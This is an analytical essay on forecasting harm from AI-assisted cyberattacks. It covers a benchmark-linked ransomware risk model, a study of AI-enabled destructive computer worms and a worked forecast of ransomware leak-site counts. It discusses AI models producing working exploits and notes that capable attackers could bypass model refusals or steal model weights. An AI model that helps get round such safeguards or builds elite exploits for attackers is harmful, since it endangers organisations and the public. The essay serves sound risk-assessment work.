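The next step links the factors to measurements of AI. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, which uses capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Neither fits every factor. They linked ransom size to Cybench because its cryptography challenges might indicate how well an AI could encrypt files, but they concede that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark. Four steps have no indicator because their baseline was already at least 85%, which left little room for AI to raise it.

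The model describes an AI by the hardest task it can do reliably and assumes that it can do all easier ones. Real results do not always fit this assumption. OpenAI's o3 had found numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 on a list of 47 flaws ranked from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so Murray and colleagues treated o3 as able to find the first 14. This credits o3 with twelve flaws it had missed and ignores three harder ones it had found.

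Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried this kind of mapping in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025). They studied a single step, in which a criminal group that has tricked an employee of a large American company must create malware and get it running there. Without AI, the chance of success was 25%. For each of five Cybench challenges, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 and 330 minutes, experts estimated the chance of success if that challenge were the hardest the group's AI could solve. Their estimates implied a 30% to 35% chance with the AI of the time and 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve the whole benchmark.

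Seven experts finished the pilot, but the results exclude two who had misread the question. The other five had worked in two groups. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is messier than the puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Murray and colleagues call this distance between a test result and its practical meaning the "inference gap", and conclude that building more puzzles won't close it. Some participants also felt that seeing the challenges in order of difficulty had raised their estimates slightly.

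### Nine experts and two rounds

Delphi elicitation collects judgements by having experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, then answer alone again. In the version used here, the discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. In the pilot, one expert's estimate for the easiest challenge fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

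For the full ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts and nine accepted. The experts estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 sets of answers per round. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion.

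Much of the disagreement was about bottlenecks that no benchmark measures. When estimating the number of crews, some experts argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is being accepted, since LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new crews to use old, publicly available ransomware without joining a group. When estimating the number of attempts, the experts agreed that AI could do much of the slow technical work, but disagreed about whether crews would want the extra attention that more attacks would bring.

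The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of crews, than about probabilities, and the gap widened as the AI tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of crews has no such limit. Some answers were also careless or overconfident. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same value for all five levels of ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's should have given wider ranges than the others, but some gave ranges that were only slightly wider.

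### Simulated experts

Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time. Murray and colleagues instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, including a malware analyst and a defensive security specialist, and asked for an estimate from each. They used one round because a second didn't improve the answers. A human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

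Both humans and simulated experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the simulated experts' figures for crews, attempts and loss were each half of the humans' figures, their total would be an eighth of the humans' total. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

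The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did, but this may only be because they were five profiles of one model, not five independent sources of opinion. Unlike the human experts' uncertainty, theirs didn't grow steadily with AI ability. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could do a harder task, even though they were told it could do all the easier ones too. This might be a mistake, or they might have considered how relevant each task was to the step. It would be sensible to use simulated experts for probabilities and pay people to estimate the quantities.

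### Putting the pieces together

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities connected by arrows. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities whose arrows point to it. In this model, the benchmark results are at the top, and choosing a level of AI ability sets the distribution of every factor below.

Monte Carlo simulation then combines these distributions into one for the total. The computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this many times (100,000 for the simulated experts' estimates). The share of results above $1 billion is the model's probability that expected annual harm exceeds $1 billion. Each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so if that expert believes AI will both attract many crews and make them more successful, the draw reflects both beliefs.

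The simulation matters because the ranges are lopsided. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible ones. If, for simplicity, the percentiles in the table serve as $a$ and $b$, the mean number of crews is 13.5 instead of 10. The mean number of attempts is 229, and the mean loss is about $918,000. With the same 6.4% chance of success, expected harm is about $180 million. The $102 million baseline is a product of most likely values, so it understates the expected value by a wide margin.

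The spread of results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual harm but not the variation in harm from year to year. A forecast for 2027 therefore needs a second layer of simulation, which draws a number of victims and a loss for each. Murray and colleagues list a version of this as a possible extension and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

### Seven of nine scenarios

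AI at the level of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, which makes this result less striking. Expected harm was significantly higher still with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

Expected harm fell in the espionage scenario and the ransomware scenario for large companies. The simulated experts said that the AI of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, and that alone can lower the mean. If the baseline range for crews is 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. An expert who keeps the most likely value at 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15 lowers the mean to 10, a fall of 26%, without believing that anything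 has changed. The two declines are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders attackers, and the same effect may have hidden some of the increase in the other scenarios.

Murray and colleagues divided each increase in harm among the four factors. In a product, a factor's share is the logarithm of its own multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. If AI raised the number of crews by 20% and the chance of success by 50%, harm would rise by 80%, and success would account for 69% of the change. No single factor contributed most in all nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker did not contribute most in any of them. The simulated experts predicted that more attempts would increase the risk of getting caught. The finding about attempts depends on the models that performed worst on quantities, so it is weak evidence against partial automation, in which AI mainly lets each crew attack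 more often.

### Are the factors independent?

An obvious objection is that the factors influence one another. More criminals should attempt an attack that succeeds more often, but the network has no arrow from success to the number of crews. For two uncertain factors $X$ and $Y$,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y]\,(1 + \rho\, c_X c_Y)$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation and $c$ is each factor's standard deviation divided by its mean. With a correlation of 0.5 and values of 0.8 for both $c$, ignoring the link understates the mean by about a quarter. Statistical tools called copulas could add the link, but someone would have to estimate the correlations, and experts are probably worse at that than at estimating the factors. An error of a quarter is small compared with the other uncertainties.

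Correlation between the steps of an attack can cause a larger error. Suppose half of all firms are lax, so that each step works 90% of the time, and half are strict, so that each works 10% of the time. Two steps in a row then succeed 41% of the time, because most attackers who pass the first step are inside a lax firm. Multiplying the average success rates of the two steps, 50% each, would give only 25%. Murray and colleagues avoid this error in principle by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before, but much of the evidence behind their baseline consists of averages over all firms.

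### Defenders who react and attacks that suddenly pay

The nine models hold defences constant. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others can add defences to the models later. Holding defences constant is still hard to justify for the highest level of AI ability, which they treated as a future state, because security companies will have such AI by the time criminals do.

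Attack numbers could also jump when an attack becomes profitable. In the baseline, a crew earns about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or perhaps $150,000 per member after costs. If AI doubled the success rate and the number of crews grew in proportion to their income, harm would rise fourfold. An expert can allow for this when estimating the number of crews, but must work out the economics unaided because each question covers only one factor. The objection is strongest for scenarios with amateur attackers, who need little money or training to start.

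### A range of two hundred to one

Multiplying a dozen guesses can produce a number that looks more exact than any of them. In the simulated experts' results for the smaller-firm ransomware scenario, the 90% range for expected annual harm with late-2025 AI runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, with a peak near $103 million. With AI that solves both benchmarks, it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a peak near $196 million. The improvement in AI roughly doubles the peak, while the top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. These peaks aren't comparable with the $102 million baseline, which comes from plain multiplication.

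Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing numbers still helps, because critics can point to the factor they disagree with. For example, a reader can find the problem with the LockBit figure, correct it and see how much the total changes.

The main alternative is to show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask directly how much damage it will cause in a year. They could then allow for defenders' reactions, new criminals and anything else that the factors leave out. But if one expert answers $200 million and another $2 billion, they may have different attacks in mind, and a forecaster can't tell from the totals where they disagree. Direct estimates are probably better for predicting the total, and factor models for explaining it. A forecaster with enough experts should collect both,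 from different people. If the direct estimate is three times the product of the factors, the forecaster can then look for what the factors are missing.

### Replacing guesses with defender data

Companies that defend networks could supply several of the inputs. The 50% chance of running code is based partly on a survey in which about half of companies had advanced monitoring software, but the results weren't broken down by company size. A security company could instead report how often its software stops intruders at that step in firms with 75 to 250 employees. The chance of gaining administrator privileges depends on multi-factor authentication, which 34% of medium-sized companies and 87% of large ones use, according to one source. Backup tests could improve the estimate for encryption, and firms that negotiate with ransomware groups know how many victims pay.

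The recovery cost affects the total more than the ransom does, and its estimate comes from a survey by the security company Sophos. Insurance claims could replace that survey as the source. In the survey, the average recovery cost across all firms fell by 46% in a single year. A drop of that size would almost cancel the doubling that the simulated experts expected from better AI.

Patching data are among the best data available, but they are harder to use in this model. An attempt starts only once a crew has found an unpatched system, and Murray and colleagues assume that crews never run out of them. Halving the number of unpatched systems would therefore leave the modelled harm unchanged. For patching to have an effect, the model needs to include the time crews spend looking for unpatched systems, so that they make fewer attempts as those systems become rarer.

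Data from defenders can't replace estimates of how many crews there are and how many attacks they attempt. Defenders see only the attacks that reach them, and a crew's failures are spread over hundreds of companies that mostly don't share records.

### Refitting the model for late 2026

Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that AI couldn't yet solve, but Claude Mythos Preview saturated Cybench four months after they published. A forecaster who enters that result gets the highest setting for every factor linked to Cybench, and any better model gets the same setting. The pilot's mapping also stops there, at 40% to 65%. Extending the curve further would be a guess, because the experts never considered a more capable AI.

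A refit therefore needs new indicators and a new round of questions. The success rate on AISI's Zero Energy network is a poor indicator on its own because GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds every time. The cost of a successful run is a better one because it can keep falling. Tests with active defenders would be better still because they are relevant to the steps where detection usually ends an attack.

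The baseline also needs a new date, and 2025 is the practical choice. A 2025 baseline includes any AI that attackers used that year, so experts estimate only the change since then.

Murray and colleagues assumed that every attacker makes full use of the AI, and suggested adding a factor for access. That factor should apply to an attacker's total uplift, not to each component separately. Suppose 28% of attackers use AI, which gives them 1.5 times as many attempts and twice the chance of success on each. Their successes triple, so total successes across all attackers rise by 56%. Applying the 28% to attempts and success separately gives a rise of only 46%, because it ignores that the same attackers get both improvements.

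The list of scenarios also needs revision. None of the nine covers an AI agent that runs most of an intrusion for a beginner, which RAND's tests now make plausible, or malware that spreads by itself. Widening the ransomware scenario would also help. Nobody publishes a count of attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees in which the intruders exploited a flaw and both copied and encrypted the files, so the estimate of 128 victims could not be confirmed even if it were correct. A model of all ransomware against firms with fewer than 1,000 employees would be cruder, but a forecaster could compare its estimates with leak sites and insurance claims every year.

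## Forecasting rare and very costly attacks

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Worms may have caused the most expensive cyberattacks on record, but there have been few such attacks. In a GovAI report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. They count two since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion in damage, WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion), both in 2017.

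A yearly average of these losses depends mostly on when someone calculates it. At the end of 2016, the average since 2009 was zero. A year later it was about $1.2 billion, and by the end of 2025 it had fallen to about $650 million. The underlying risk may not have changed in that time. For events this rare, it is better to forecast the chance of an attack above a stated size and estimate the possible damage separately.

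### Two worms from one leak

By 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built EternalBlue, a tool that exploited flaws in the way Windows computers share files. Building it reportedly took NSA analysts nearly a year. The NSA used the tool for spying until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it, along with other NSA exploits. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tools a month later.

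On 12 May, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread across the internet. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a researcher triggered a kill switch that its makers had left in the code. On 27 June, Russian hackers released NotPetya through an accounting program that most Ukrainian firms used. It showed a ransom note, but victims could not recover their files. It also reached companies such as Maersk, a shipping firm whose Ukrainian offices were connected to the rest of its network.

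Halstead and Righetti describe the leak as a natural experiment because it suddenly gave everyone exploits that only a leading state had possessed. No major worm had appeared since 2008. Two appeared within eleven weeks of the leak, and their dataset, which runs to 2023, has none after that. They conclude that the main bottleneck is what they call an "elite exploit", which infects a computer without any action by the user, lets the attacker run any program on it remotely, gives that program at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems.

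Prices support this view. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If individual hackers could build these exploits, the price would collapse, because there are so many such hackers.

The evidence that nothing else holds attackers back is weaker. After the leak, anyone could download the tools, and some amateurs surely wanted to use them, yet both destructive worms came from states. Even though a state built WannaCry, it was full of mistakes. An unknown developer released a worm called EternalRocks, which used seven of the leaked tools, but it did no damage and the developer soon withdrew it. Amateurs may have run out of time, since most computer owners would have installed the fix within months. Or writing the rest of the worm may be a second bottleneck, which would still stop a lone hacker whose AI could only write exploits. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that good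 at exploits could probably help with the rest.

### One event in 26 years

By their estimates, NotPetya is the only worm of this kind to have cost at least $10 billion between 1998 and 2023. One event in 26 years is a base rate of about 4% a year. To see how little a single event tells us, suppose such attacks arrive independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year. The lower end of a 90% interval is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one or more in 26 years. The upper end is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one or none:

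$$1 - e^{-26\lambda} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 0.002$$

$$e^{-26\lambda}(1 + 26\lambda) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 0.18$$

The record is therefore consistent with an annual probability anywhere from 0.2% to 18%, or from one attack every 500 years to one every five or six years.

Even this interval is too narrow, because neither assumption is quite true. WannaCry and NotPetya both came from the same leak, so they weren't independent. The rate has probably changed too. Amateurs released many large worms before 2005, mostly by email, and then Microsoft introduced better spam filters and regular patches. A forecaster who thinks only the period since 2009 resembles the present would get one event in 17 years, or 6% a year.

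The count also depends on which loss figures the forecaster accepts. *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?*, from the insurance data supplier Verisk, gives $15 billion for the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000, $37 billion for Sobig and $38 billion for Mydoom. Of the three, only ILOVEYOU damaged data in the sense used here. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiles the best-known dataset of cyber catastrophes, has higher figures still. In The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, eight of his 21 events, not including NotPetya, exceed $14.8 billion. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* uses his figures to put NotPetya at $11.9 billion, so at least nine events exceed $10 billion.

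| Loss figures | What counts | Events of at least $10 billion | Yearly rate over 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | Data-damaging worms | 1 | 4% |
| Verisk | Data-damaging worms | 2 | 8% |
| Verisk | All worms | 4 | 15% |
| The Loop | All cyber catastrophes | At least 9 | At least 35% |

The older figures deserve little trust. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for Sobig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Where sources disagree, Johansmeyer uses the highest estimate, because he wants to show that cyber losses are smaller than people fear even on generous assumptions. His Columbia University slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (January 2026), call the estimates for early years "debatable". Many of the largest came from the consultancy mi2g, whose unpublished model implied that damage rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American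 organisations showed a 1.6-fold rise. Halstead and Righetti wouldn't be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. Dividing Verisk's figures by ten would leave all three older worms below $4 billion.

NotPetya is close to the $10 billion threshold. The estimate that it cost $10 billion relies on a study of eight companies, which lost $1.8 billion directly while their customers lost $7.3 billion in profits. Competitors probably gained some of those profits. A cruder method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's estimate, gives only $2.6 billion. If NotPetya cost less than $10 billion, the record contains no attack that reached the threshold, and it shows only that the rate is probably below 12%.

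More recent events don't change the count. Johansmeyer told War on the Rocks that he had added four of them, including the attack on the payments company Change Healthcare and the faulty CrowdStrike update, but together they cost only $8 billion to $10 billion. A base rate of 4% is a reasonable starting point, or 8% for someone who accepts the ILOVEYOU figure.

### Losses that strike many clients at once

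Insurers have to estimate the size of rare, very costly attacks because one attack could produce thousands of claims, a risk they call accumulation. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the claims instead come from the failure of one cloud provider that every client uses, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

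Insurers can't see a risk like this in past claims until it happens, so they build scenarios. They choose something many clients share, such as an operating system, then estimate how many companies would be hit, how long they would be out of action and what that would cost. In 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, did this for an imaginary worm called Bashe, which spreads by email and encrypts files. It reaches between 250,000 and 613,000 companies and typically infects about 15% of the computers in each. Lloyd's added up lost revenue, ransoms and $350 to clean each computer, then estimated the knock-on losses of suppliers and customers. The total was $85 billion in the mildest version and $193 billion in the worst. An earlier exercise by Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence, reported by Fortune (2017), put the losses from a major attack on cloud services at about $53 billion on average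 and up to $121.4 billion.

These estimates cover how severe an attack would be, but not how likely it is or how much insurers would pay. Lloyd's considered the Bashe scenarios unlikely but plausible, which could mean one year in 50 or one in 1,000. The expected annual loss would be 20 times as high in the first case. Only two of the twelve events in Verisk's table led to meaningful insurance losses.

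Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the cost of a worm today. Simple extrapolation from WannaCry in 2017 gives a much larger figure. Its infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before the kill switch stopped them. Another 13 hours at that pace would have infected 444 million computers, at an implied cost of $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject this figure for good reasons. Companies would have disconnected their networks, and the worm would have slowed as it ran out of new computers to infect. Costs also don't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work.

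### Who could do it and who would

To estimate AI's effect, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes. For each class $i$, they estimate the chance $c_i$ that its members could build and release such a worm, and the chance $w_i$ that at least one member would be willing to do so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i w_i)$$

Multiplying $P$ by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major attack of the year. The estimate leaves out later attacks because the first might inspire imitators or lead companies to improve their defences.

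Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters also gave estimates in a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Twenty-one people answered the first wave in mid-2025, and 17 answered the second around the turn of the year. Only four of the 17 were experts. The table shows the median answers, assuming no further progress in AI.

| Attackers | Can build an elite exploit (Halstead and Righetti) | Willing (Halstead and Righetti) | Willing (experts) | Willing (superforecasters) |
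|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 0.1% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of ten, such as criminal groups | 6% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| States such as the US, China and Russia | 95% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Everyone agrees that at least one lone hacker is bound to be willing to release a major worm, since there are perhaps a million hobbyists and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals. They disagree about the other classes of attacker, which greatly changes the estimated risk. Multiplying each group's own median estimates for ability and willingness gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Most of the experts' figure comes from the strongest states. These states can already build the worm, so the result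 depends largely on how willing they are estimated to be.

History supports the low estimates. Criminal groups could have released a destructive worm between 1998 and 2008, but none did. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. A worm is also a poor way to collect ransoms. WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received about $250,000, while North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. Strong states have better uses for a rare exploit, such as spying, and a worm can also harm the country that releases it, as NotPetya did when it damaged Russian companies.

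However, North Korea and Russia each released a worm within months of getting the right tools. A war between major powers could also remove much of the restraint, and peaceful years provide little evidence about how states would act in such a war. The experts' 35% still seems too high, because at that annual rate there would be only about a 3% chance of eight years without an attack by one of these states. Halstead and Righetti's 3% to 4% may be too low for North Korea, which has few computers online and so has less to fear from a worm that spreads out of control.

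### If AI could write the exploit

The survey then asked respondents to assume that a study finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to build an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and that the model has open weights and no safeguards. In the factor model, this advance adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm. The 90% intervals span one to two orders of magnitude.

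A quarter of 10,000 to 100,000 hackers is 2,500 to 25,000 people. The model has no separate factor for the number of people in a class, which Halstead and Righetti say they would now add. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 2,500 hackers have an elite exploit, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to release a worm. If 8% of them can write the rest of the worm, there are 200 capable people and an 18% chance of an attack. If instead there is an 8% chance that all 2,500 can write it, and otherwise none can, the chance of an attack is 7%. The model treats each class as a single unit, which is closer to the second case.

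Respondents also estimated the risk directly, without breaking it into factors. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41% with the advance, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the chance without the advance. These ratios imply estimates without the advance of about 12% for the expert and 5% for the superforecaster, whose estimate is close to the base rate.

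These direct estimates are lower than the factor model implies. The model's 38% and 26% are for any major worm, including those that cost only $1 billion. If half of major worms cost more than $10 billion, the comparable figures are 19% and 13%, still well above the direct estimates of 12% and 5%. The two waves had different respondents, which may explain some of the gap among experts. Respondents can also easily say that someone would be willing to attack without noticing how many attacks that implies. The direct estimates of the probability of an attack look more believable because they fit the record better.

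The direct estimates of total damage are harder to believe. The median expert expected $15 billion from all such worms in 2026 without the advance and $67 billion with it. For superforecasters, the figures were $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the baselines implausible, since the record suggests about $1 billion a year. One likely cause is that few people can tell by intuition whether they believe the chance of an extreme event is 0.1% or 0.01%. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which adds $5.5 billion to the expected loss at the midpoint of that range. A 0.01% chance would add only $550 million.

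The researchers chose experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, and respondents had no chance to discuss their answers. The survey is still useful for estimating how much the advance would multiply the risk. Both groups expected a factor of roughly two to five, however the question was asked.

### Safeguards and a four-month head start

The survey compared unrestricted release with two alternatives. In one, the model stays closed, refuses to help with exploits and has protections against users who try to trick it. In the other, four large software companies and three groups of vetted bug hunters get an unrestricted version four months before its weights become public. The median respondent in each group thought both alternatives would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individual estimates of the effect varied widely.

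Respondents expected a model's refusals to work mainly against lone hackers, since stronger groups could bypass them or steal the model. A forecaster should therefore expect refusals to help a lot if the new danger seems likely to come from thousands of individuals, but very little if it seems likely to come from states.

Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be long enough. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of popular software now install a fix within two weeks to three months. If it takes three months, only the flaws that defenders found and fixed in the first month would be patched on 90% of machines by the time the weights were released. A head start also helps less with equipment that nobody updates.

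Project Glasswing has since given defenders a similar head start. It lasted less than five months if GLM-5.3 is capable enough to count as ending it.

### When the expected date moves

According to the report's summary, the median expert in mid-2025 expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 instead. Both sets of dates soon looked too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also built an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that met every part of the definition of an elite exploit except reach, because too few machines run FreeBSD. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would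 meet the threshold.

A study of moderately skilled hackers would settle this question, but nobody has published one. Attackers may also have other ways to create a worm that causes costly damage, such as combining several weaker exploits. Scientific American describes a laboratory prototype of a worm that uses AI to look for different weaknesses as it spreads. The GovAI model does not include this kind of worm.

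The conditional estimates remain usable even though the dates were wrong. If $q$ is the chance that attackers have a model that meets the threshold, the superforecasters' medians give a yearly risk of

$$q \times 15\% + (1 - q) \times 5\%$$

The chance of a $10 billion worm is 6% if $q$ is 10%, and 10% if $q$ is 50%. A low $q$ for 2027 is hard to defend after GLM-5.3, though it would have followed from the 2029 date. A value near 50% seems reasonable, although the survey's conditional estimates were for 2026 and defenders have better AI now.

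A year without such an attack will do little to test this forecast, because the chance of one is 95% if the true risk is 5% a year and 85% if it is 15%. It would take about 21 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Elite exploits are more common than worms and may give an earlier warning. In a preliminary analysis, Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search Google's records of zero-days found in real attacks. They identified about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. At the earlier rate, a year with five or more would occur about once in 700 years, so either attackers are using more of them or defenders have become better at catching them.

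## A worked forecast of ransomware victims

Ransomware groups name thousands of victims a year, so a forecaster can find out within months whether a forecast of that number was any good. Suppose a forecaster takes up this question on 31 December 2025:

> How many organisations will ransomware groups name on leak sites from 1 January to 30 September 2026, according to Travelers?

The American insurer Travelers has quarterly leak-site counts going back to 2021. Its 2026 reports cite supporting data from eCrime.ch, which monitors criminal sites.

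### What a leak-site count leaves out

Groups usually post a name only when the victim refuses to pay, so Travelers' *Q2 2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) treats the count as a subset of all attacks. The count can therefore rise because more victims refuse. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that half the clients of GuidePoint Security, which negotiates with ransomware groups, paid in the third quarter of 2025 and just under 21% paid a year later. If groups name everyone who refuses and nobody who pays, that change would raise the count by 58% even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

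GuidePoint had only 18 cases in the earlier quarter and 29 in the later one, most of them severe, so the true fall was probably smaller. But even a fall from 30% to 20% would add 14% to the number of named victims. The same thing may have happened in 2024, when ransom revenue fell 35% while that number rose 15%, according to CLM, an association for insurance claims professionals.

Criminals write the lists themselves, and they can invent a victim or repost files that another group stole. A constant share of false names wouldn't affect the growth rate, but if the share rose from, say, 5% to 10%, the count would rise about 6% with no increase in real victims. Dates can also be wrong. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a group called DeadLock that posted most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, apparently from older attacks.

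The count covers extortion victims who didn't pay, and many of the named organisations never had a file encrypted. Attacks that only stole data made up 57% of the 2025 total at the cyber insurer Resilience, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows ‘New Economics’ of Cybercrime* (2026).

The great advantage of leak-site counts is that they don't depend on victims coming forward. BetaNews' *Q3 ransomware attacks up 36 percent year-on-year* cites the security company BlackFog's estimate that nearly 85% of attacks in the third quarter of 2025, about 1,510, went unreported. That implies a total of roughly 1,780, close to the leak-site counts for the quarter, so BlackFog probably learned of most of the unreported attacks from the criminals' leak sites.

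### The starting count

The forecaster needs a base for the same nine months of 2025. Travelers (2025) counted 2,241 victims in the first quarter, 1,485 in the second and 1,658 in the third.

| Travelers' count | First nine months | Fourth quarter | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,580 | 1,663 | 5,243 |
| 2025 | 5,384 | 2,453 | 7,837 |

The 2024 total, from Travelers' *2024 Q4 Cyber Threat Report* (2025), was 15% higher than the 2023 total. Growth rose to about 50% in 2025, measured over either the full year or the first nine months. The 2025 total was nearly three times the 2022 total (Travelers, 2026), which implies growth of roughly 70% in 2023.

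Travelers (2025) reported that the Cl0p group posted hundreds of victims in early 2025 after exploiting a single flaw on a large scale. If 300 of the 5,384 victims in the base came from that campaign (300 is an invented figure), growth measured without them would be about eight percentage points higher, unless 2026 had a similar campaign.

### Three forecasts

Each forecast multiplies the 2025 count by a trend, a factor for exposure and a factor for AI adoption. The inputs are illustrative.

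| | No AI effect | Partial effect | Strong scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend without AI | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Change in exposure | None | Up 30% | Doubles |
| Exposure factor | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Attacks by AI users, before uplift | Stays at 3% | 3% to 9% | 3% to 30% |
| Adoption factor | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.51 |
| Median growth | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Median number of victims | 5,900 | 7,000 | 10,800 |

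For the exposure factor, we assume that 20% of breaches begin with an exploited flaw, which was Verizon's latest figure at the end of 2025. A 30% increase in exposure therefore raises the total by 6%.

For adoption, the table again assumes that AI triples its users' successful attacks. In the partial forecast the factor is

$$\frac{1 + 0.09 \times 2}{1 + 0.03 \times 2} \approx 1.11$$

The division removes the AI effect already present in the 2025 count.

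Each forecast also needs a spread. We can use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.2, about how much the logarithms of annual growth varied from 2023 to 2025. The 80% interval then runs from the median divided by 1.29 to the median times 1.29, which is about 5,400 to 9,000 for the partial forecast.

A forecaster who can't choose between the three can give each a weight of one third. The mixture has a median of about 7,400 victims and an 80% interval from 5,100 to 12,000. This interval is much wider than the interval for any one of the three because it also allows for the possibility that two of them are wrong.

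### The outcome

Stevenson (2026) reports in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* that Travelers counted 7,561 victims. That is 40% more than a year earlier and close to the middle of the mixture.

Bayes' rule turns the outcome into new weights. Each forecast's old weight is multiplied by the probability density it gave to what happened, and the results are rescaled to add up to one:

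$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,e^{-z_i^2/2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-z_j^2/2}}, \quad z_i = \frac{\ln 1.404 - \ln m_i}{0.2}$$

Here $m_i$ is the forecast's median growth factor, and $z_i$ is the distance of the outcome from it in standard deviations.

| | Median growth factor | $z$ | $e^{-z^2/2}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 1.1 | 1.22 | 0.474 | 29% |
| Partial effect | 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.928 | 58% |
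| Strong scaling | 2.0 | −1.77 | 0.210 | 13% |

The partial forecast is favored two to one over the forecast of no AI effect. This is weak evidence even at face value, and a wider spread would weaken it further. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the weights would be 33%, 44% and 23%.

### What a different trend does to the verdict

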